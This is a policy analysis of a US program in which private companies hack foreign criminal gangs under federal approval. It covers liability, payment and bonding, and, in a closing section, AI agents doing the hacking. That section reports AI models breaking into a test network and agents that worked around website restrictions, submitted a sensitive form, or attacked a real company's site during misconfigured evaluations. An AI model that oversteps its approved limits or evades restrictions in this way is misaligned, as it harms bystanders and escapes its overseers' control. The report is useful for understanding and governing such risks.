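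Another defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot's father sued a helicopter manufacturer over the design of an escape hatch after his son crashed and drowned. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a state design-defect claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. *Boyle* could help a company that builds a hacking tool to federal specifications. It is less useful to a company that provides a service, though warning the government of dangers is good practice for anyone proposing an operation.

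### What the Supreme Court decided in *Hencely*

In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who had confronted the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber, who had used the company's tools to build the bomb. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

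A federal appeals court threw out the suit, ruling that federal law displaced all such claims arising from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that nothing in the Constitution, federal statutes or the Court's precedents barred a state-law suit over conduct the government had "neither ordered nor authorized."

Cooper and Chertoff describe the decision as a limit on contractors' sovereign immunity, but the Court was ruling on preemption, or whether federal law displaces state law. Immunity would protect a company in the program from the whole lawsuit, while preemption would remove only the state-law claims and leave a federal claim under the CFAA in place. Cooper and Chertoff are still right that a company acting beyond its approval could be liable for the damage.

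Thomas also used an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still follow a state's safety rules, so federal law doesn't displace them. The same reasoning applies to hacking. Suppose the directors' approval names a server to wipe but doesn't mention checking for other customers' files. The company could have done both, so a person who lost data could sue over the failure to check, and the approval might not be a defense.

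Obeying orders does not always prevent liability either. The opinion cites an 1804 case in which Captain Little seized a Danish ship on the navy secretary's instructions. Little had to pay the owner damages because the instructions went beyond what Congress had allowed. A participating company should therefore want to know which legal power supports its operation, as well as who signed the approval.

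Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that lawsuits like Hencely's would expose sensitive documents and force military commanders to testify about their decisions. A lawsuit over a covert hacking operation would raise the same concern. But Alito based his legal argument on the federal government's exclusive power to wage war, so it would do little to protect companies working for law enforcement.

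Secrecy could also hurt the company. To use the *Yearsley* defense, it would have to prove what the government had authorized, and the government might refuse to let it show the approval in open court. If an operation leads to criminal charges against a gang member, the defendant's lawyers might demand the company's code and the undisclosed software flaws it used, and might cross-examine its staff, according to Crowell & Moring.

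### Foreign police and foreign courts

Most countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission, even when the intruder is abroad. Cooley points out that a US government contract is not a defense under another country's hacking law and does not protect a company from lawsuits there. The United States has promoted such laws and belongs to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires members to outlaw unauthorized access and generally makes it an extraditable offense.

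The federal government could refuse to extradite a company's employee from the United States, but it has much less influence once the employee is abroad. Italy, for example, extradited a Chinese citizen accused of hacking for a Chinese contractor. A company could keep its operators' names secret and restrict their travel, but employees may want to travel again after they change jobs or retire. Multinational companies also have offices, bank accounts and local managers that a foreign court can reach.

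Spying would probably provoke a milder reaction than destruction. The Pentagon's proposed pilot for contractors, which is separate from the program, would let them access systems but not disrupt or damage them. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, compared such access to unlocking a door without permission, which might be a minor trespass rather than a burglary. Even a minor trespass can lead to an arrest, though.

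Foreign civil courts may not protect a company either. In *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi*, the UK Supreme Court held that foreign states that hack people in the UK cannot claim state immunity when those people sue in tort. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites the case as a sign of the general legal risk in cross-border operations. The case concerned a government, but its reasoning also weakens a contractor's position. International law would probably treat an approved operation as an act of the United States, so a company might hope to share US immunity in a foreign court, but the United States may have no immunity in the UK for hacking people there. Paul, Weiss adds that whether a company could use a defense similar to *Yearsley* would depend on the country.

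### Insurance and investors

Insurance might not fill these gaps. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder rather than those it carries out, and liability policies commonly exclude intentional or criminal acts. A company could argue that the government had made its hacking lawful, but the insurer could answer that it was still a crime in the country where the server was. WilmerHale warned in March that losses from especially high-risk work might be uninsurable.

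Retaliation could cause a separate loss. Crowell & Moring cite the US operation against Flax Typhoon, a group of China-based hackers. The hackers responded by flooding their opponent with internet traffic, and stopped only when they learned that they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not count on its identity to stop an attack. If the attackers had a government's backing, the company's insurance might also exclude the loss.

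Publicly traded companies would have to decide what to tell investors. They generally must disclose certain material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. Cooper and Chertoff ask whether participation in a covert operation could be material. It probably would not be for a large defense contractor with a small surveillance contract. For a cybersecurity firm that sells most of its products in Europe, possible prosecution there could matter a great deal. Securities law might then require a company to disclose something its contract required it to keep secret. The company would do better to resolve that conflict with the government before signing.

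### A clinic on a shared server

Suppose a ransomware gang and a medical clinic in the same foreign country rent space on one server. A participating company proposes to wipe the server, and the operation destroys the clinic's patient records. Nobody dies, but the clinic has to close for two weeks.

The company's legal position depends mainly on what the executive directors approved. They might have known about the clinic, judged that serious injury was unlikely, and approved wiping the whole machine. Or they might have approved deleting only the gang's files, in which case the operator wiped the clinic's by mistake.

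| Exposure | The company wiped the whole machine, as approved | The company was supposed to delete only the gang's files |
|---|---|---|
| Federal charges | The CFAA exemption probably applies, but no court has confirmed that it covers contractors | The exemption may not cover the extra damage, though charges are unlikely for an honest mistake |
| State charges | Some argument for Supremacy Clause immunity | A much weaker argument |
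| Lawsuit in the US | A good *Yearsley* defense if the approval was lawful | No *Yearsley* defense for the excess, and *Hencely* lets state-law claims proceed |
| Charges or a lawsuit abroad | US approval may not count as a defense | The same exposure, without US approval for the damage |
| Contract with the government | Whatever protection the company negotiated | Possible loss of its bond and its place in the program |

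The approval protects the company only if the directors had the power to give it. If evidence later showed that the directors knew patients would probably be seriously hurt, the clinic could argue that the ban on critical outcomes made the approval invalid, so the company was liable even though it had followed its orders. The clinic would have another good argument if the company had seen medical files during an earlier surveillance operation and did not mention them in its proposal, because the directors would not have knowingly authorized the damage.

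A foreign clinic whose server is wiped in an operation may have the least chance of compensation when everyone followed the rules. The company would have a good defense in an American court, and the clinic probably could not recover from the US government either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The clinic might sue in its own country, but would then have to collect any award from the company. It would have a better case if the operator made a mistake. Either way, it would first have to find out who wiped the server, and the public memorandum does not require anyone to tell it.

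If the clinic were American, the legal review should have identified a US person's data before the directors approved the operation. If the company discovered the clinic's files only during the operation, it might have to stop and notify the NCC. If it carried on, it would exceed its orders, and prosecutors in its home state would have an obvious local victim.

### Companies that only supply information

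A bank or trucking company that tells a participating company about an attack faces much less legal risk, because it does not hack anyone. But the memorandum gives it no new protection for sharing the information. Customers might claim that the bank or trucking company broke a privacy promise, or it might lose the right to keep a lawyer's report confidential. Cooley advises suppliers to find out how their data and name could end up in a federally authorized operation.

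The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information if they share it in the way the act requires. Those companies also keep legal privileges that disclosure might otherwise waive. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat.

The act covers technical details, such as the address of a malicious server or a sample of malware, as long as the purpose is to protect systems or information. A company could reasonably argue that helping to disable a ransomware server serves that purpose, though the act does not let companies damage other people's systems. The act less clearly covers a bank's records of customers who sent money to a fake investment site. Fraud accounts for most of the losses that prompted the program, so many suppliers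 could have little protection for their most useful information.

The act has also been close to expiring for more than a year. The extension in force for most of 2026 ran until 30 September, according to Legis1, a site that covers legislation. On 1 September, Cooper and Chertoff expected another short extension, to 11 December. In early November, a coalition of 35 industry groups was urging Congress to renew the protections before the current stopgap ran out in December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The House had included an extension in its version of the annual defense bill, The Record reported, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

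The act was therefore still in force in early December, with days left and no known long-term renewal. If it expires, its protections will still cover information that companies shared beforehand, but not anything they share afterward. A company considering a multi-year agreement to supply threat data would have good reason to wait.

Other companies could become involved without their consent. Cooley notes that a cloud or hosting provider may not know about an operation on its servers until something breaks. A security firm investigating an intrusion for a foreign client might discover that the intruder was a participating company. The firm would then have to choose between telling its client and protecting a US operation, perhaps one run by a company that buys the firm's threat data.

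### Will large companies accept the risk?

In October, Bailey (2026) argued in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble of the Administration’s Cyber Operations* that executives at companies able to act at scale are unlikely to take on operations with ill-defined legal and operational risks. At the August webinar, Bailey had described participating companies as "buying a lot of risk without much protection." Months before the memorandum, an article from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said of joint operations in general that chief executives and general counsels "will not assume ill-defined risk."

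The argument is persuasive for the largest technology companies. They have customers and staff in many countries, and they can already sue criminals or disable accounts on their own services without breaking into anyone's system. A government contract would have to be very large to justify risking a criminal case in Germany or Japan. The argument is less persuasive for defense contractors, which are used to secret work and mostly sell to the US government, and for small offensive cyber firms with no foreign offices.

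If the large technology companies stay out, the program will lose much of the capacity that justified it. Jen Ellis, a security policy specialist on the same panel, suggested that large companies might hire firms without international operations to do the work, though it was unclear whether the program would allow this. This would partly protect the large companies' foreign business, but the firm doing the hacking could have too little money to compensate a clinic it harmed.

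### Indemnity, a safe harbor or a temporary shield

The quickest remedy is an indemnity clause in which the government agrees to pay a company's legal costs and damages. Cooley and Paul, Weiss both advise companies to examine this clause closely before they sign. But WilmerHale explains that the Antideficiency Act generally bars open-ended indemnities, because officials may not commit the government to spending that Congress has not approved. One exception is a 1958 law under which the president can let agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work that would help the national defense. An operation against a gang attacking power stations might qualify, but one against a romance scam would be hard to justify on those grounds.

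A capped indemnity would avoid the spending problem and might be enough for a small surveillance operation, but it would not prevent lawsuits or keep employees out of prison. The Justice Department could also promise in writing not to prosecute approved conduct, but that promise would not bind states or foreign countries.

Congress could do more by creating a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies if they meet certain conditions. It could amend section 1030(f) to name contractors acting under written federal direction and override state laws that conflict with their orders. *Hencely* mentions that Congress has already directed lawsuits away from contractors in an atomic weapons testing program and from employees of certain federally funded health centers. Fluor's defense failed partly because Congress had shown that it knew how to write such a statute but had not written one for Fluor.

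CSIS proposes that Congress give every company in the program "blanket legal protection" at first, then decide after one year which protections are healthy and necessary. This would make it easier to recruit companies before anyone knows what typically goes wrong. It would also give companies the broadest protection when they had the least experience and the government was still working out its procedures. A year may be too short to learn which protections are needed, because the program could carry out only a few operations in that time and a victim might need longer to discover who was responsible.

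The main objection to immunity is that it gives companies less reason to be careful. Checking a server for other customers' files can delay an operation. A company will make the check if it might have to pay for the losses of a clinic that uses the same server, but with blanket protection it may skip the check unless the directors insist. Immunity would also leave the clinic with the losses from an operation meant to help Americans. The $1 million bond that the departments may require does not solve this, because under the memorandum it is a penalty for breaking the contract and is not set aside for victims.

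On the other hand, companies that fear lawsuits may become too cautious to be useful, or may refuse to take part. In a separate opinion in the GEO case, Alito accepted that this kind of concern has some merit for government contractors, but did not think it justified treating their defense as immunity.

The better approach would be to protect companies that follow their orders and make the government pay for the damage those orders cause. A statute could let the clinic bring a claim against the United States, but it would also have to lift the Tort Claims Act's exclusion of foreign claims. A cheaper alternative is an administrative fund. The military already pays some foreign civilians for harm its personnel cause outside combat. Companies would stay liable for damage they caused by exceeding their orders, so they would still have a reason to check the server. Protecting employees from arrest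 abroad would still require the host country's consent to the operation, or at least its agreement not to prosecute.

No law specifically protecting participating companies from prosecution and lawsuits was known to be in place by early December 2026. The Supreme Court has ruled that *Yearsley* is a defense and not immunity, and that federal contractors can face state-law suits over conduct the government did not order or authorize. DiMolfetta reported in mid-October that the protections for participating companies were unresolved, and the administration has not announced a solution since. The departments have published no contract with an indemnity clause or a promise not to prosecute. No court is known to have ruled on whether the CFAA exemption or Supremacy Clause immunity covers a company in the program.

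## How would companies be paid?

By early December 2026, the administration had not announced how or how much it would pay participating companies. The memorandum requires contracts but sets no fee, and in mid-October DiMolfetta described payment as unresolved. Neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security is known to have published a solicitation, the notice inviting companies to bid for work.

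The payment method will also affect which gangs the program targets, because companies propose the targets. A fee for each operation would give them a reason to look for easy ones, and a share of seized money would give them a reason to ignore gangs with little to seize.

### What the memorandum settles

The White House memorandum does not specify who pays whom under the commercial agreements that participating companies may make. A bank could pay a security firm to look for threats against the bank, or the firm could pay the bank for its fraud data. The memorandum also makes the program "subject to the availability of appropriations," a standard clause in presidential directives that means Congress has to provide the money.

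No known appropriation mentions the program. The administration requested $118.39 billion for Homeland Security for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). It released its budget request on 3 April 2026, four months before Trump signed the memorandum, so the request could not have included a line for the program. The $1 billion that Congress set aside for offensive cyber operations in 2025 went to the military, so the two departments cannot simply draw on it.

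The two departments could probably pay for a few early operations from their existing budgets for investigations. A hundred operations a year at an assumed price of $300,000 each would cost $30 million, which is small for either department. The staff to review and supervise them would cost extra.

### Why companies can't simply volunteer

The White House has described participation as voluntary, meaning that no company has to join, but whether companies can work for free is a separate question. The Antideficiency Act, which limits indemnities, also generally bars officials from accepting voluntary services, so that an agency can't let a company do the work first and leave Congress with a bill it feels obliged to pay. An official who knowingly and willfully breaks this rule can face up to two years in prison.

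The act has an exception for emergencies that threaten human life or property. It might cover help during an attack on a hospital's network, but it does not cover the government's regular work unless stopping that work would create an imminent threat. A standing program against online fraud would be hard to justify under this exception.

The government has long distinguished voluntary services from gratuitous ones, where the provider agrees in writing beforehand that it will never ask for payment. A company could probably donate its work under a carefully written contract. It would then try to profit in other ways, perhaps by using what it learned inside a gang's servers to sell security products. The contract would need to limit how the company used that information.

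Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the program's arrangements might resemble joint botnet takedowns by companies and police. But they expect future solicitations to address payment, because the memorandum requires contracts and the Antideficiency Act limits unpaid work for the government.

A weakness of the comparison with takedowns is that a company can have its own reasons to join a takedown, while a company in this program would act exclusively on the government's behalf. *From Chaos to Capability*, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's report on a 2025 roundtable of thirty experts at Dartmouth College, describes the operation against Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. In May 2025 the Justice Department used a criminal warrant to seize websites that distributed it, while Microsoft brought a civil case to block 2,300 related domains. Microsoft was protecting its own customers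 and products, so the government did not need to pay it.

### Paying for time or for a finished job

An ordinary service contract is the most likely model, because the government already buys offensive cyber work this way. Participants in the Dartmouth roundtable said some contractors sit beside government officials and conduct operations themselves. If so, hands-on hacking by contractors is less new than much coverage of the program implies, at least in military and intelligence work.

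Cyber Command's spending gives an idea of the scale. It budgeted $52 million in 2025 for contract experts to support a task force that specializes in quickly gaining access to targets' devices. In October 2026 Leidos, a large defense contractor, announced a five-year, $160 million award to support the command, an average of $32 million a year. EconoTimes' *Leidos Says It Received a $160 Million U.S. Cyber Command Award* (2026) lists operational planning, threat assessment and cyber defense among the tasks.

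Under an hourly contract, a company can take on a difficult target without risking a loss, but it also earns more by staying longer. If five operators each billed $200 an hour and worked 160 hours a month, the company would collect $160,000 for every month it spent inside a gang's network. Officials would struggle to tell when it was dragging out the work, because patient surveillance sometimes produces the best intelligence. An approval that expired after 30 days would at least make the company justify an extension.

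A fixed price gives a company no reason to prolong an operation, but it rewards skipping precautions. If the government agrees to pay $300,000 to wipe a server, every hour the company spends checking for other customers' files reduces its profit. Fixed prices are also a poor fit for hacking because the work is unpredictable. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus point out that researchers cannot know in advance which software flaws they will find or how long those flaws will stay usable. A sensible company would therefore charge a large margin for a hard target or decline the job.

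The table uses invented figures to show how a company's profit could depend on the payment model. In this example, the company's costs are $120,000 a month and all three operations succeed.

| Target | Work needed | Money in the gang's wallet | Profit at $160,000 a month | Profit at $300,000 per operation | Profit from 33% of the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank website | 1 month | None | $40,000 | $180,000 | –$120,000 |
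| Ransomware gang that attacks hospitals | 4 months | $1 million | $160,000 | –$180,000 | –$150,000 |
| Investment scam network | 2 months | $10 million | $80,000 | $60,000 | $3.06 million |

The company would make money by pursuing the ransomware gang only if it billed for its time. It would go after fake websites if it were paid a flat fee, and the scam network if it were paid a share of the wallet's contents.

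### Paying for each operation

The government could partly correct this problem by setting different prices for different targets, such as $1 million for the ransomware gang and $50,000 for the fake website. It would then have to decide how much harm each target does, relying partly on evidence from companies. A company would have a reason to describe a small gang as a major threat to get the higher price.

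Companies could also split their work into more packages, because "package" is undefined and could cover twenty servers or just one. If the government paid for each approval, a company would submit twenty packages instead of one, and the executive directors would have far more paperwork to review.

DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus propose a narrower version in which the government pays a public bounty for access. A vetted company would break into the system of a listed low-risk target, such as a cryptocurrency scam or a ransomware group, and give the government enough evidence to confirm that it had reached the right target. The company's role would end once it was paid, and officials would decide what to do with the access. Some participants suggested starting the list with hackers who already face indictments or civil judgments.

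The proposal has two advantages over a fee for each approved attack. The government would pay only for access it had checked, and the company would earn nothing extra by causing damage. But access can disappear within hours if the criminals change a password. The report acknowledges that the FBI and the National Security Agency would need more staff to use the access they bought. Without that staff, the government could pay for logins that expire before anyone uses them.

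### Fees from victims

The commercial agreements could bring in private money. A bank could pay a participating company to investigate the groups that steal from its customers and to prepare proposals against them. The bank could not simply buy the operation itself, because the company may act only on the government's behalf. Agencies also generally may not add outside money to their budgets without permission from Congress. Directly funding a federal operation might conflict with that rule even if the bank paid the company rather than the agency.

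Victim fees would cost taxpayers little, and victims often know which groups are hurting them. But the program would tend to serve the victims who could pay. A bank could keep a security firm on retainer, but a retiree who had lost $80,000 to a fake investment site could not. The directors might then consider the gang that robbed the bank before the gang that ran the fake site, even if the second gang had taken more money from more people.

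The fees would also encourage companies to exaggerate threats, since a frightened client will pay for more monitoring and more proposals. The client would have little chance of checking the results, because the operation would be secret and the target abroad.

Kapko (2026), in *Ransomware recovery CEO indicted after allegedly paying hackers and pocketing millions*, reports that prosecutors accused Zohar Pinhasi of deceiving clients who wanted to avoid paying criminals. Pinhasi allegedly paid the hackers while presenting the work as a specialized recovery service. The allegations don't involve the program, but they show how easily a victim who cannot see the technical work could pay for something quite different from what the seller promised.

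Companies must disclose these agreements to the NCC, but the memorandum does not expressly require them to disclose prices. If they did, reviewers could see, for example, whether a client had promised a $500,000 bonus for an operation against a particular group.

### A share of the loot

Governments once issued letters of marque, which let privateers earn money from the ships they captured. A privateer brought a captured ship into port, where a court decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was, the privateer's owners and crew divided the proceeds from the ship and its cargo. The government got extra naval capacity without paying wages. But privateers generally preferred merchant ships to warships, because warships carried less to sell and were more dangerous to attack.

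Representative David Schweikert's 2025 bill to revive letters of marque has no clear rule on who would keep the property that holders seized. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), from the congressman's office, describes the holders as licensed cyber operators. The August memorandum does not give companies a share of seized property. Devin Lynch, a former cyber policy director at the White House, notes in an essay for Aspen Digital that participating companies "take no prizes."

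DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus suggest paying a company 33 percent of a cryptocurrency wallet's contents after a successful seizure. They estimate that $10 billion to $16 billion leaves the United States in cryptocurrency scams each year, and cite reporting that wallets linked to crime hold more than $75 billion.

If criminals keep their cryptocurrency with an exchange, the government can seize it by serving a warrant on the exchange. If they hold it themselves, somebody needs the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words that can restore control of the wallet. A company might find the phrase in a file on a scammer's laptop. A former official at the roundtable said that the Justice Department had obtained seizure warrants within 24 hours of getting a seed phrase.

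A seizure gives the government control of the money but not ownership. To own it, the government needs a forfeiture, usually by court order, and must show that the money is connected to a crime. Victims and innocent owners can make claims, and the Justice Department can return forfeited money to people who lost it. Federal law also lets the government share forfeited property with state and local police and with foreign governments that helped, but private companies are not eligible.

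The Justice Department can pay rewards from its forfeiture fund for information that leads to a forfeiture. Homeland Security's agencies use a separate Treasury fund. The statute limits a Justice Department award to $500,000 or a quarter of what the government recovers, whichever is less, unless the attorney general personally approves a larger sum and notifies Congress. A company that led the department to the $10 million wallet in the table could receive up to $500,000 under the ordinary limit, compared with $3.3 million under the 33 percent proposal. Routine payments of a third would probably need a new law.

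Paying companies a percentage could reward them disproportionately for the largest seizures. In October 2025 American and British authorities seized about $15 billion from six wallets that belonged to the owner of a Cambodia-based scam empire. A third of that would be almost $5 billion. By comparison, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report that a larger defense company bought Kudu Dynamics, an established offensive cyber firm, for $300 million. A cap on each award would prevent such large payouts without removing the incentive to look for wallets.

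Victims have the best reason to object to companies taking a share, because the money in a scammer's wallet is often theirs. They would get less back unless the government paid the companies from another source. Supporters could reply that some wallets would never be found without the companies, and that victims would rather recover two-thirds of their money than none. That argument applies only to wallets the government would not have seized anyway, which officials would have to judge in every case.

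The share could encourage theft. A dishonest company could steal cryptocurrency, move it through a wallet that looked like a scammer's, report the wallet, and collect a legitimate-looking payment from the Justice Department. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus recognize this risk and propose that applicants consent to having their assets and spending monitored. Honest companies would still neglect criminals with empty wallets, including gangs that do great damage but spend or launder their money quickly.

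### The $1 million bond

The memorandum orders the executive directors to write procedures that authorize the two departments to require a bond or escrow from a company, so either department can choose not to require one. Many early reports nevertheless treated the bond as mandatory. TechRadar's *Trump signs memo calling for cyber privateers to conduct cyberattacks abroad*, for instance, states in its headline that companies "have to escrow $1 million to join."

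If a department uses this power to require a bond, the bond must be at least $1 million, and the memorandum sets no maximum. Unless the departments can rely on some other power, they cannot require a smaller bond, such as $100,000, from a small firm that only conducts surveillance.

The company forfeits the bond if it fails to comply with its contract. The memorandum does not distinguish minor breaches, such as a late report, from serious ones, such as an attack on the wrong country's power grid, but the contract could. Companies must report when they exceed their approved limits, but if the contract is drafted carelessly, a company might hide a mistake to avoid losing $1 million. The contract should let a company keep its bond if it stops and reports promptly, and reserve forfeiture for recklessness or concealment.

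Lynch sees the bond as evidence that the program is privateering under another name. The Continental Congress required bonds of $5,000, or $10,000 for larger vessels, when it formalized privateering in 1776, and Congress required them again in 1812. The text of Schweikert's bill also requires a bond, in an amount the president would set. Lynch distinguishes these bonds from the performance bonds that federal contractors often post, which guarantee that the government gets what it paid for. The program's bond would instead regulate how a company uses force on the government's behalf.

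Posting a bond makes a participating company resemble a privateer, but the company needs written approval for each operation, whereas privateers chose their own targets under a general license and profited from what they captured. The comparison would become much stronger if the departments also paid companies a share of what they seized.

### What small firms could afford

The bond could keep out the small companies that the memorandum wants in the program. Suppose a small company earns a $200,000 profit on an operation but has a 20 percent chance of forfeiting a $1 million bond. Its expected loss is also $200,000, which cancels the profit.

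A careful firm should face a much lower risk. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $50,000, and the operation still looks worthwhile. But over ten separate operations with the same risk, the firm would have about a 40 percent chance of forfeiting the bond at least once. A large contractor could absorb that loss, but a small firm would need the profits from five successful operations to recover it, and might no longer have a contract that lets it earn them.

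If the firm bought the bond from a surety company, it would not have to lock up $1 million in cash. But a surety that pays the government, unlike an insurer, normally has the right to recover the money from the firm. It might also ask for a lot of collateral, since it has no record of past operations from which to estimate the risk.

Rejected proposals could cost a small firm as much as the bond. If each proposal takes $50,000 of work and the directors approve one in four, the firm spends $200,000 on proposals for every operation it carries out. Large contractors can often recover some of these costs through their other government contracts. A small firm that earns money only from approved operations has to cover them itself, and may wait months for its first payment.

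Private investors may not fill the funding gap. According to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, venture capital funds tend to avoid offensive cyber firms because most of these firms sell expertise by the hour to a few government customers. One change in policy can wipe out their revenue, and secrecy makes it hard to show investors any results. They recommend pilot programs, small-business research grants and more flexible contracts, so that firms can develop products instead of selling hours. They cite Anduril, a defense company that paid for its own research and got its first contract through a border agency's pilot.

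Anduril also had venture capital, which a five-person hacking firm may lack. The departments could pay such a firm a modest fixed price for every competent proposal, whether or not the directors approved it, and then pay for approved operations by the hour up to a limit. They could waive the bond for surveillance and require it for destructive work. This would cost the government more at the start, but a small firm could afford to propose a difficult target, or to advise against attacking one.

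## What changes when AI systems do the hacking?

The White House memorandum orders the NCC to use automation to streamline the program "wherever appropriate." It has no rule for AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal on their own. The public text neither permits nor forbids a participating company to send an agent into a gang's server.

The automation clause concerns the NCC's own work, so a company could not cite it as permission. Permission would have to come from the executive directors' written approval of the operation. Other parts of the memorandum seem to assume that people do the hacking. For example, a company must meet standards for "personnel vetting," but the memorandum does not mention testing a model before use. The operating procedures could add such a test.

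### What the latest models can do

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network where it tests how well AI models can hack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

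The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, writes that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The designers did not plant a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its main systems, and AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research systems. To do this, the models ran experiments, devised new techniques and built their own tools.

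| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took about five hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If a human operator costs $200 an hour, $168 buys about 50 minutes of work.

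The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Automated software watched for intrusions, but no security staff were there to respond. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

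A gang's rented server may be simpler than a corporate network, but its owners might notice an intruder and fight back, which nobody did in the test. Results on real systems are also more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI systems are getting better at hacking so quickly that the operating procedures the directors wrote for October's agents could already be out of date. As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

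### Would the government still need companies?

Cheap AI agents weaken the argument that the government needs companies for their skilled operators, because a small federal team could run many agents itself. Using a federal team would also avoid the question of whether the exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers contractors.

But breaking in is only part of the work. The Dartmouth roundtable of October 2025 also counted building tools and producing effects as offensive cyber. Somebody must identify the gang, check whether it has ties to a state, supervise the AI agent and use what the agent finds. Companies would keep their advantage in threat data, and some probably have more experience running agents than the Justice Department does. The government might hire them for their data and engineers, with less of its spending going to operators' hours.

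Small firms could gain the most. A five-person firm that can run one operation at a time might run ten with AI agents, and its rejected proposals would cost less if an agent drafted them. But cheaper hacking would not reduce the $1 million bond, and a firm running ten times as many operations would have many more chances to forfeit it.

Booz Allen, a large federal contractor, tested 18 AI models on breaking into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. If this holds more widely, a participating company may not need the most capable model.

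The government is also adopting agents. DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, made up of agents. Defense One has reported that the government is also buying AI tools for offensive work, including developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Neither report shows that a contractor already lets an agent attack real targets for the government, though any such work would probably be secret.

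### More proposals than two directors can read

Agents could also find targets and fill in the proposal templates, which would add to the executive directors' workload. If twenty companies each submitted two proposals every working day, each director would have 12 minutes per proposal, even if they spent an entire eight-hour day on reviews.

Delays in approving operations would also matter more. Steptoe argues that US courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve cyber operations, and it sees an advantage in having the executive branch coordinate the program. But the directors could also be too slow once an intrusion takes only hours. A two-day review would take about three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

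Besides running routine checks, the NCC could have a model summarize long proposals and point out their risks. But a director who signs whatever a model recommends exercises little judgment. If the company and the NCC used the same model to write and check a proposal, both could also miss the same problem, such as a clinic that rents space on the target server. The NCC could reduce this risk by using a different model from the company's and having staff review a random sample of the proposals that the software rated as safe.

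### Approving steps that nobody has chosen yet

An approval covers an operation that the company has described in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and much of its usefulness comes from this freedom. In AISI's test, the mistake in the router's settings made it possible to reach protected systems in a way that the network's designers had not intended. A director who approved an attack based on the designers' description of the network would have had a poor idea of how it might unfold.

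The directors would know less about the risks if the approval left the method open. But if it listed every permitted technique, the agent would have to stop and ask whenever it found a better one, and would lose much of its speed.

Agents also don't always respect limits. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which the company's model, Claude, took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it submitted a sensitive form. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

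Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. None of them was a federal hacking operation, so they can't be used to estimate the program's failure rate. They are relevant because the limits in an approval would also be obstacles to an agent's goal. Getting around a restriction may cause only a nuisance during an office task, but it could do more harm during an attack, when the agent already has hacking tools and a reason to use them.

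An agent can also cause harm while following its instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

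Something similar could easily happen in the program. Hosting companies reassign internet addresses, so an address that belonged to a gang when the directors signed the approval might belong to a bakery a week later. A human operator would probably notice the change. An agent might too, but if the company had given fifty agents the same outdated list, several could damage the bakery's system before anyone intervened.

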